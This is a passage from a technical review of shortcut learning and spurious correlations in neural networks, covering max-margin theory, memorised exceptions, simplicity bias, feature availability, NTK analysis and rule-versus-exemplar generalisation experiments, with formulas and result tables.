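Half the sum of these gives u, and half the difference gives v. For large t,

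- u ≈ ln(2√(p(1 − p)) · t)
- v ≈ ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

So the distractor's weight levels off, while the discriminant's weight keeps growing, though only logarithmically. The ratio v/u does go to zero, but it takes a very long time:

| p | ρ | Final value of v | v/u at t = 1,000 | v/u at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

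At the very start of training, v/u = 2p − 1 = ρ. All the pictures have about the same loss then, so each affects the weights about equally, and v grows because the majority pictures that raise it outnumber the minority pictures that lower it. Later, the minority pictures have smaller margins and therefore larger gradients than the majority, which stops v from growing. By then, however, all the gradients are so small that u needs an enormous number of steps to outgrow v's early gain.

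If the distractor takes the values ±B, the first step changes v and u by amounts in the ratio ρB to 1, so v grows faster at first whenever ρB is above 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a more complicated model, with the strengths of the two features in place of B and 1.

The leftover weight does not necessarily cause mistakes. On the four points, a minority picture has a margin of u − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is positive as soon as training starts, so the classifier never misclassifies one. For a prediction to change, the distractor must be more than u/v times as large as the discriminant. With p = 0.9, that threshold is about 5.8 at t = 1,000 and 12 at t = 1,000,000. A picture could exceed it if the test backgrounds are much more vivid than the training ones, or if the animal is hard to make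 out.

Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to any task that meets the five constraints, provided that the discriminant features have the same distribution in the majority and minority examples. The ratio of the distractor's contribution to the discriminant's is then at least of the order of

ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t

and at most of the order of

ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both numerators are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. At p = 0.9 they are 0.38 and 2.2. The exact four-point solution is about 1.1/ln(0.6t), which has the same form, but the theorem has unspecified constants, so it can't predict the ratio for a particular dataset. This mechanism depends directly on ρ, unlike geometric skew. The final value of v in the four-point data is ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), a function of ρ alone.

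### Copying images to separate the two skews

Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ones ten to one. This experiment isolates statistical skew because duplicate images add to the gradient without adding to the conditions that a max-margin classifier must meet.

In the digit task, the distractor was an extra colour channel whose pixels were either all off or all on. The balanced control set had 30,000 majority and 30,000 minority images, and the skewed set had 300,000 majority and 30,000 minority images. A fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, was trained on each set.

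The CIFAR-10 experiment used ten copies each of 5,000 photographs, with a different pattern of coloured lines on each copy. Each class was assigned one of the ten patterns, so a tenth of the images in this control set had the pattern that matched their class. A second version of the training set included extra copies of the matching images, so that they made up about nine tenths of the total. A ResNet was trained on each version.

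The skewed set made the network more vulnerable in both tasks, and shorter training can't explain the difference. If both networks trained for the same number of epochs, the one with the skewed set took several times as many steps. By the formulas above, the additional steps should have made it less reliant on the distractor.

However, the CIFAR-10 control network, whose training data had neither skew, was not completely robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that something else about how networks learn representations was responsible.

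### Memorised exceptions and the preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a positive weight on the distractor does not by itself make a classifier fail, and they give an example of one that still scores 100% at test. They look for conditions under which accuracy on the minority groups falls below chance.

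Their main example has 300 features. One is the discriminant, which equals the label (±1). Another is a distractor of ±10, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss. It reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% at test. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% when the distractor agreed with the label and about 30% when it disagreed. Test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the poor test accuracy was not due to a failure to minimise the training loss.

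Because the distractor is ten times as large as the discriminant, a weight of 0.1 on it has as much effect as a weight of 1 on the discriminant. A small weight on the distractor is therefore enough to classify the majority correctly, which leaves about 100 exceptions. Each exception has its own noise, and random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can fit the exceptions individually by adding a little of each one's noise to its weights. With d features, this raises the exceptions' margins in proportion to d but changes the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. New minority examples have new noise, so the memorised noise doesn't help classify them, and the distractor usually determines the prediction.

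Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the minority groups are small and the distractor is large. Suppose k of the n training examples are in the minority groups, with k below n/10. If d is at least some constant times k ln(3n), and the distractor's size exceeds another constant times √(d/k), then with high probability the distractor contributes more to the max-margin classifier's output than the discriminant does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. Since d may be smaller than n, the failure can occur with fewer weights than training examples, whereas many earlier explanations assumed it required more. The theorem may not cover their own experiment, where k ln(3n) is about 800 and d is 300, because the first constant would have to be below about 0.37.

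This example can also count as a case of geometric skew, if the noise is grouped with the discriminant features. Suppose the noise vectors are perpendicular and have squared length d. The smallest norm needed to fit k examples using both the discriminant and the noise is then √(k/(k + d)). With d = 10,000, that is 0.10 for 100 examples and 0.30 for 1,000. The norm grows with the number of examples because noise becomes a less efficient way to fit them, even if all the cows are equally easy to recognise.

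Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared a similar model with and without noise, keeping the agreement rate at 0.9. Without noise, the classifier learned the distractor first, but its errors on the minority examples then shifted it to the discriminant, and it did well on both kinds of test example. With noise, it memorised the minority examples, so no errors remained to correct its reliance on the distractor. In this setting, the correlation caused failure only when the classifier could also memorise the minority examples.

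The distractor's scale also matters. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a max-margin classifier favours directions in which the data vary most, because small weights along them can change the output a lot. Whitening transforms the features so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. In simulations with 1,000 examples and an agreement rate of 0.9, whitening brought accuracy close to 100% with the same training examples and labels, even on the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

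Puli and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is called the logistic loss when there are two classes. It keeps falling as margins grow, even on examples the classifier already gets right, so nothing discourages the large margins that the distractor gives to the majority. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer features than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must ignore both the distractor and the noise.

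To test the idea on real networks, Puli and colleagues tried four losses that discourage overly large margins. All four raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of online comments. On Waterbirds it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. The baseline is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found, partly because Puli and colleagues tuned the training settings for the worst group. These are averages over only two training runs, but the improvement on all three datasets supports the margin account. That account is incomplete, though, since even the best of these losses left about a fifth of the worst Waterbirds group misclassified.

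### What linear theory leaves open

The proofs so far cover linear classifiers with fixed features, though some of the underlying results carry over to networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same max-margin bias for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) lists related work by Chizat and Bach on networks with one hidden layer, and by Lyu and Li on deeper ones. But a deep network learns its own features during training, and these may mix the discriminant with the distractor. In that case the fifth constraint fails inside the network even if it holds for the input.

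The evidence that larger datasets need larger weights is also weaker for deep networks. The margin has no agreed definition in these networks, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of digit images. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it levelled off as the dataset grew if the learning rate decayed during training, and kept growing only if the learning rate was fixed.

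In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) directly analyse a two-layer nonlinear network. The distractor is a single input, and the discriminant is whether two other inputs differ, which no linear boundary can capture. They prove that the network learns the distractor first and exponentially fast. The majority examples then have large margins, which slows further learning, and the discriminant remains suppressed. After about as many examples as the network would need to learn the discriminant without the distractor, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. Every training step uses fresh examples, so the network has no fixed set of exceptions to memorise.

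The proof requires the share of minority examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the discriminant without forgetting the distractor. Their discriminant is also much harder to learn than their distractor, so the theorem does not show how much a nonlinear network would rely on a distractor that is no easier to learn.

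## Which features networks learn first and rely on

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a task in which the distractor is much easier to learn than the discriminant. Natural features often differ in difficulty too. Grass can fill most of a photograph and looks much the same everywhere, while a cow may take up a small part of it and face any direction.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the correct label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. In a balanced table, a distractor's predictivity is the agreement rate p, so it carries the same information as ρ, but ρ does not depend on availability.

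### Tests that set two features against each other

The simplest way to compare the availability of two features is to make them equally predictive. In a *cue-conflict* test, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, so either the animal or the ground is enough for a perfect score. Researchers then test the network on a picture of a cow on sand. If the network classifies it as a camel, it relied more on the ground than on the animal, and a difference in predictivity can't explain why. Averaging the results over many pictures gives a measure called feature-level bias.

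Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify objects by texture, while people use shape. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, which is shaped like a cat but has wrinkled skin more like an elephant's. But nobody controlled how well texture and shape predict the labels in ImageNet, so the networks' preference for texture may partly come from the data.

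In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew images that each contained one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. To find out what a network represented, they froze it and trained a linear classifier to read the shape, texture or colour from the activity of its upper layers. Even in untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks followed the same order, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers, the less favoured feature became harder to decode than it was in the untrained network.

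In a second experiment, the easier feature was less predictive. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on a combination of inputs and requires a nonlinear network. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied more on the linear feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. If the two features' mismatches with the label are independent, the best rule is to follow the XOR feature whenever the two disagree, so relying on the linear feature lowers accuracy in-distribution as well.

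Researchers call such a preference *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. A feature along which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four. In one of their datasets, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the linear feature's values among the test examples, the networks' performance fell to chance. When they shuffled the other 49 features instead, the outputs hardly changed. Networks also ignored the more complex features when the linear one was slightly noisy and therefore the least predictive.

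This result is hard to reconcile with the max-margin theory. A boundary that used all 50 features would separate the classes by a larger margin, but the networks learned a simple boundary with a small one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later analyzed the bias rigorously for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

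Hermann and colleagues built a task in which they could adjust each property without touching the other. Every example has two hidden numbers, z₁ for the distractor and z₂ for the discriminant. Each has a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +μ in one class and −μ in the other, so a larger μ means higher predictivity. The network doesn't receive these numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

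x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions of length 1. Raising a₁ makes the distractor larger in the input without making it more informative. Neither feature determines the label completely, and the discriminant is simply the more reliable one, with a predictivity of 0.9. Since even the best possible classifier may make some use of the distractor, the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did.

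When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They relied too much on a distractor 64 times as large as the discriminant, even though the distractor's predictivity was only 0.85. Adding layers increased the bias, which was comparatively small in linear networks.

The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on a large distractor, but it could use noise to memorise the exceptions. Here the inputs vary in only two directions, so the classifier has no noise it can use to memorise exceptions.

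Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ increases with its predictivity. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to μ ≈ 1.28 and μ ≈ 0.25, so the weaker feature would need to be about five times as large to have more influence. The rule is only qualitative, because the derivation assumes that examples of the same class are nearly identical and replaces the network's kernel with a simpler function.

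The same trade-off appears in images. When a ResNet-18 could classify images by a coloured square or a less predictive coloured circle, it relied on the circle if the circle was large enough. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell as the researchers made the background more predictive, and it fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. At the same predictivity, networks did better when the researchers made the background less prominent relative to the bird by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour.

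### How an early lead becomes dominance

The XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar can be used to follow the effect of availability through training. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two entries differ. The distractor is x₃, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, so ρ = 1 − 2λ. The network has one layer of ReLU units, each with d incoming weights and one outgoing weight. The weights start at a small scale θ, and the learning rate η scales each training step.

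1. *Alignment.* Within about √(log d)/(η√d) steps, each unit's weight on x₃ takes on the same sign as its outgoing weight.
2. *Growth.* Over the next log(log d)/η steps or so, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. Its initial growth rate is proportional to ½ − λ, or ρ/2, so a stronger correlation speeds it up.
3. *Suppression.* For most of training, the weight on x₃ keeps growing more and more slowly, while the weights on the discriminant hardly grow at all.

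The distractor gets ahead in the second phase because x₃ is informative by itself, so most examples push its weight in the same direction. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is informative alone. A unit benefits from a weight on x₁ only if it already has a suitable weight on x₂, and at first both are tiny. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a weight of size w changes per step by

- η(w + θ) for the distractor
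- at most η(w + θ/√d) for the discriminant.

Both weights can grow by a similar percentage per step, but the distractor's weight gets an initial push about √d times as large, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the push is about 100 times as large.

Suppression begins once the distractor largely determines the output. Margins are then about +γ for majority examples and about −γ for minority examples. The gradient from a majority example shrinks roughly like e^(−γ), and nearly all the examples from which the network could learn the discriminant are in the majority groups. A stronger distractor raises γ, which slows the learning of the discriminant exponentially. The minority examples still have large gradients, but there are too few to compensate.

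The distractor stops growing when the pull of the minority balances that of the majority, which happens at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

In the proof, λ is so small that training ends before this point. For larger λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised single unit. Once the distractor has levelled off, the discriminant's weight grows at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and overtakes the distractor's after a time of about ln(√γ*/w₀)/R, where w₀ is its size at that moment. For w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these times (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate):

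| λ | ρ | γ* | R | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 |

At high correlations, a small increase in ρ can greatly delay learning of the discriminant. Learning also slows as ρ falls below about 0.6, but only because the idealisation ties the unit's outgoing weight to its distractor weight, so a weak distractor keeps the whole unit small. In simulations with 100 inputs and large enough λ, several units learned the discriminant around step 500, and the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples correctly.

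### Learning speed and final influence

A feature that a network learns first need not be the one it relies on most at the end. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, treat the two questions separately. Their tool is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network this kernel stays nearly constant during training. Mathematically, it splits into independent patterns of outputs over the training set, and each pattern i has an eigenvalue κᵢ. With a squared-error loss, the error along that pattern shrinks as

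e^(−ηκᵢt).

The network therefore learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue ten times as fast.

Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for linear networks on data that form clusters, such as cows on grass. In the simplest case, the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at the same distance m from the origin. If a cluster contains a share s of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters, then the cluster's direction has

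- an eigenvalue of κ = σ² + sm²
- a final weight of size sm/(σ² + sm²).

Both increase with s, so the network learns the directions of the majority groups faster and also relies on them more. This is their explanation of why distractors correspond to large eigenvalues. But the two effects trade off. Take a majority group with 45% of the data, a minority group with 5%, and m = 1:

| Variance within clusters (σ²) | Majority's speed relative to minority's | Majority's final weight relative to minority's |
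|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

The two ratios always multiply to 9, the ratio of the group sizes. When the clusters are tight, the network learns the majority much sooner but ends up giving both groups nearly equal weight. When the clusters are spread out, it learns both groups at similar speeds but relies far more on the majority. These formulas show the general tendency but don't model the photographs themselves, because they treat the groups as unrelated directions, while cows on grass and cows on sand both contain the animal.

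The variance also matters for the argument of Puli and colleagues, who attributed reliance on the distractor to the preference for large margins. Lim and colleagues prove that as a penalty on large outputs gets stronger, a linear network's boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which can still depend on the distractor. In Puli and colleagues' example, the discriminant was always exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier could give every example the same margin by using the discriminant alone. When the discriminant varies within each class, a classifier usually can't do this, and the distractor helps reduce the remaining error.

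The proofs cover only linear networks. To extend the idea, Lim and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a labelling based on the distractor matched the large eigenvalues better than the correct labels did. But they chose that labelling by inspecting the network's predictions, so the test is somewhat circular. A better test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner as the distractor. The patch matched the large eigenvalues more closely as it grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

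### Whether the preference lasts

If the distractor's lead is temporary, longer or different training might remove it. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, makes networks abandon distractors. They assume that the solution based on the distractor has a larger squared norm, V₁, than the one based on the discriminant, V₂. If weight decay of strength ω shrinks the squared norm by a factor of about 1 − ηω per step, getting from one to the other takes on the order of

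(1/(ηω)) ln(V₁/V₂)

steps. The assumption is doubtful. In geometric skew, using the distractor makes the weights smaller, and Truong and Truong themselves say at one point that the distractor solution has the lower norm.

In their main experiment, they added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 pictures, with a colour that matched the class 95% of the time, and tested the networks on pictures without borders. The results don't show a consistent benefit from stronger decay:

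| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

Intermediate weight decay helped the two larger networks. But when Truong and Truong replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, another way of rescaling activity inside the network, the weights shrank about as much and accuracy was only 50.5%, so shrinking weights are not enough. The predicted delay also did not match the timing on CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% whatever the decay. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the distractor, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as decay increased.

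Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead use the randomness of training to explain which features a network relies on. They model each training example as a player with two strategies, in which its gradient mainly strengthens either the part of the network that handles the discriminant or the part that handles the distractor. The payoff is the drop in that example's own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. If every step uses all the examples, the payoff depends on the strategies of the whole population. Once the distractor has an early lead, the discriminant strategy has the higher payoff only if more than half the population uses it, so under their assumptions the population ends up with the distractor strategy. If every step uses a small random batch, some batches happen to contain many examples with the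 discriminant strategy. It has the higher payoff in those batches and can spread to the whole population.

They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the images and digit class for 17%, and the network learned colour first. After training on all the examples at once, the examples' gradients still clustered by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they clustered by digit class. Test accuracy was 97.10% with all the examples at once and 98.06% with batches of 128, but both figures are in-distribution and so are weak evidence about reliance on colour. Smaller batches also reduced distractor bias, which the researchers measured using examples where the two features conflict. Adding noise to the images increased this bias, which fits Bayat and colleagues' finding that noise lets a classifier memorise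 the exceptions.

The game depends on strong assumptions, including that the network has separate parts for the two features from early in training. Small batches also lead to many more updates per pass through the data, so randomness may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What the network still encodes

A network that relies on a spurious feature for its predictions may still represent the core feature. The method in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) retrains only the last layer, so it can work only if the earlier layers already represent the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption had no theoretical justification. In their own simulations with constant λ, some units specialised in the core feature and others in the spurious one.

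Li and colleagues found a similar division in a network trained on Colored MNIST. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer twice, once to classify digits and once to classify colours, with a penalty that favoured using few units. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, three carried the digit information and one carried the colour information. The network may already have been relying on the digits, so this is not a clear case of a network keeping a discriminant it does not use.

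Hermann and Lampinen found that in their image experiments, features the network didn't need for its task usually remained partly decodable. In the binary task, however, they could reliably decode the XOR feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. Individual inputs from the XOR half were still decodable with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some information about them without combining them. A network that relies on another feature may therefore still represent one like colour or shape, but may never compute one that requires a difficult combination of inputs.

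### When neither feature is easier

Availability helps predict which feature a network will use when the training data allow either, but a network can fail without preferring one. In the four-point data, the animal and the ground were equally available, and gradient descent still gave the ground some weight whenever it agreed with the label more than half the time. A network with no preference can also make errors on a cue-conflict test. Suppose a network has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand, and classifies new pictures by their overall similarity to the old ones. A camel on grass shares its animal with one class and its ground with the other. If both count equally, the network misclassifies half of such pictures, even though its feature-level bias is zero.

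## Experiments that hold the correlation fixed

On a cue-conflict test, a learner that classifies by overall similarity gets the same average score as one that picks one of the two features at random and always uses it. To tell them apart, Dasgupta and colleagues borrowed a design from cognitive psychology, where researchers have long studied whether people sort objects by a rule or by comparing them with remembered examples. The design also allows a direct test of the claim about size, because it can produce training sets with the same ρ but a different mix of groups.

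### Daxes and feps

Suppose a learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", so colour is the discriminant and shape is the distractor. After training, the learner has to name a green circle, which it has never seen.

A *rule-based* learner looks for the fewest features that separate the two categories and ignores the rest. An *exemplar-based* learner compares the green circle with the training objects on every feature and chooses the category it resembles most. If neither has a prior preference for colour or shape, they should answer as follows:

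| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds (dax), purple circles (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep), purple circles (fep) | Dax | Either |

In cue conflict, the rule-based learner could have adopted either rule, and for the exemplar-based learner, the green circle shares one feature with each category. People would probably say "fep", because they tend to extend a name to objects of the same shape.

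In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a diamond, so circles are new. Both learners should classify a green circle as a "dax", since only the daxes have anything in common with it. This baseline checks that the learner has learned the discriminant and can handle an unfamiliar distractor value.

Partial exposure adds purple circles. The rule-based learner has now seen feps of both shapes and still classifies by colour, as people typically do. For the exemplar-based learner, the purple diamonds are irrelevant because they share neither feature with the green circle, which leaves the same tie as in cue conflict. The purple circles don't force this learner away from colour, because classifying by colour already gets them right.

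Exemplar-based answers are not always worse. In some domains, circles follow different rules from diamonds, and a learner that applied the diamond rule everywhere would overgeneralise.

#### The two measures

Let A(CC), A(ZS) and A(PE) be the accuracy on the held-out combination after training in cue conflict, zero shot and partial exposure. Then

- feature-level bias = A(CC) − 0.5
- EvR = A(ZS) − A(PE)

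A positive feature-level bias means that the learner prefers the discriminant, and a negative one means that it prefers the distractor. EvR is 0 for a purely rule-based learner. For an exemplar-based learner that gets everything right in zero shot and has no preferred feature, EvR is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But a purely exemplar-based learner scores the same after partial exposure as in cue conflict, so its EvR can be above 0.5 if it prefers the distractor. EvR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the feature-level bias.

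With 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, and camels on grass as the held-out group, the three conditions look like this:

| Condition | π0 | π1 | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| Zero shot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | Undefined |
| Partial exposure | 0.5 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 | 0.58 |

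The number of pictures and the balance between the classes stay the same, so neither can explain a difference in accuracy.

### Points, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first used points in a plane, with one coordinate as the discriminant and the other as the distractor. Each group was a round cloud of points, and the two coordinates were interchangeable, so feature-level bias was zero by design.

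Logistic regression with a linear boundary had an EvR of about zero. The max-margin calculation from the four-point data gives the same result. With a constant term added to the classifier, the smallest weights that give all three partial-exposure groups a margin of at least 1 are u = 1 and v = 0, so the distractor gets no weight even though ρ is 0.58.

Gaussian processes, a type of kernel model that predicts from nearby training points, were at the other extreme. Their EvR was high, and higher still when a shorter length-scale made each point's influence more local. A neural network with two hidden units fell in between. Widening it to 16 units raised its EvR, but a network with four layers of four units did not differ in EvR from the wider one.

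To check the measure, the researchers gave the logistic regression an extra input, the product of the two coordinates. This allowed a curved boundary, and EvR rose well above zero. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, reduced EvR, and an L1 penalty, which tends to set unneeded weights to exactly zero, eliminated it. A rule-based learner is defined by its use of few features, so these results are good evidence that EvR measures what it should.

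#### "Film" as a distractor

The second task was to classify film reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which occurs in roughly half of the reviews and is about equally common in positive and negative ones. The researchers could therefore create any correlation they wanted by choosing which reviews to include. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, and measured accuracy on the held-out combination:

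| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

The feature-level bias is −0.30, so the networks used the word "film" more readily than the sentiment. With no examples of the word in training (zero-shot), they still classified reviews containing it well. When the word appeared in training only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to well below chance.

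The EvR of 0.54 reflects both the preference for "film" and exemplar-based generalization. Because of that preference, a purely exemplar-based network would have scored 19.7% after partial exposure, not 50%. The actual score was about 10 points higher, a sixth of the distance from the cue-conflict score to the zero-shot score. The networks therefore learned only a little from seeing that reviews without the word could have either sentiment.

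#### CelebA

Dasgupta and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to compare features that differed in how hard they were to learn. They trained ResNets with 10, 18 or 34 layers and six widths on six pairs of features, and kept only the networks that reached 75% accuracy on new pictures from the training distribution. Gender was easier to learn than high cheekbones, while an open mouth and lipstick were about equally easy.

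EvR was never significantly negative, but it varied with feature-level bias. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a line to the results for the six pairs and used it to estimate EvR at zero feature-level bias. The estimate was positive, so networks did worse after partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition even when neither feature was easier. The same effect appears with the blond men, whom ERM networks classify poorly, since discarding an entire neighbouring group of pictures raised accuracy on them.

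Six pairs are not many for a fitted line, and five of them include gender, so they aren't independent. EvR showed no trend with network width or depth. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that any network able to learn such complex features is already flexible enough to show the full bias.

### The equal-correlation control

Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58, so the drop in accuracy might simply be the effect of ρ. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues trained on other tables with the same ρ:

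| Setting (π0, π1) | ρ | Share of camels on grass | Share of grass pictures that show cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure (0.5, 0) | 0.58 | 0% | 100% |
| Points (0.519, 0.01) | 0.58 | 1% | 98% |
| Points (0.661, 0.1) | 0.58 | 10% | 87% |
| Faces (0.825, 0.25) | 0.58 | 25% | 77% |

Dasgupta and colleagues tested a network with 16 hidden units on the points. Its accuracy on the held-out group was much closer to the zero-shot level than after partial exposure. With the faces, the gap from the zero-shot level disappeared for feature pairs without a feature-level bias. They conclude that sensitivity to spurious correlation can't explain EvR.

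The secure part of this conclusion is that ρ does not determine how a learner will extrapolate, since training sets with the same ρ led to very different accuracy on the same group. This answers the question that the duplication experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues left open, and it contradicts the simplest form of the claim about size.

But the control does not show that the correlation plays no part in the failure after partial exposure, because the control settings also change something else. When π1 = 0, the formula for ρ becomes

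ρ = (π0/2) / √((π0/2)(1 − π0/2)) = √(π0/(2 − π0)).

When π1 is zero, ρ increases steadily with π0, so only π0 = 0.5 gives a ρ of 0.58. Every other setting with this ρ has π1 above zero, so the training set includes examples of the combination used in the test. In the CelebA training sets, which had roughly 4,000 to 40,000 pictures, these examples make up a quarter of one class, or about 500 to 5,000 pictures. A network that has trained on hundreds of examples of a combination is no longer extrapolating when it is tested on that combination.

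The results are therefore compatible with the view that the correlation does cause the failure but counterexamples can prevent it. In partial exposure, every grass picture shows a cow. At (0.825, 0.25), nearly a quarter of grass pictures show camels, so a network that relied on the grass would make many mistakes in training. The CoinRun agents also improved after a few counterexamples, which fits this view.

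#### Why two binary features are not enough

With two binary features, no control can keep the held-out group empty, let the distractor vary, and set ρ to 0, which would be cleaner. If π1 = 0, ρ approaches 0 only as π0 also approaches 0, and in that limit the distractor doesn't vary.

If two features are statistically independent in the training data, the share of examples with a given combination of values is the product of the shares of each value. For example, if half the pictures show cows and half show grass, a quarter show cows on grass. The product of two positive numbers can't be zero, so if both values appear in training but never together, the features must be associated. Any test on an unseen combination of familiar values therefore requires training data in which the features are associated.

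Zero shot avoids this by keeping the distractor constant, but then β = 0 and ρ is undefined, because the formula gives 0/0. Treating ρ as zero there is natural, since it approaches zero as π0 and π1 approach zero. Even with that convention, going from zero shot to partial exposure both gives the distractor a second value and pairs that value with only one class, and EvR measures the combined effect of these two changes.

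### Two ways to lower the correlation

From partial exposure, one can reduce ρ by lowering π0, which removes cows on grass, or by raising π1, which adds camels on grass. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two at equal values of ρ:

| Data | ρ | By removing cows on grass (π0, π1) | By adding camels on grass (π0, π1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.563 | (0.481, 0) | (0.5, 0.01) |
| Points and faces | 0.436 | (0.32, 0) | (0.5, 0.1) |
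| Faces | 0.258 | (0.125, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) |

The paper reports a difference for the points but contradicts itself about the direction. The main text says that raising π1 leads to more rule-based generalisation than lowering π0, but the appendix says that raising π1 increases EvR more, which would mean less rule-based generalisation.

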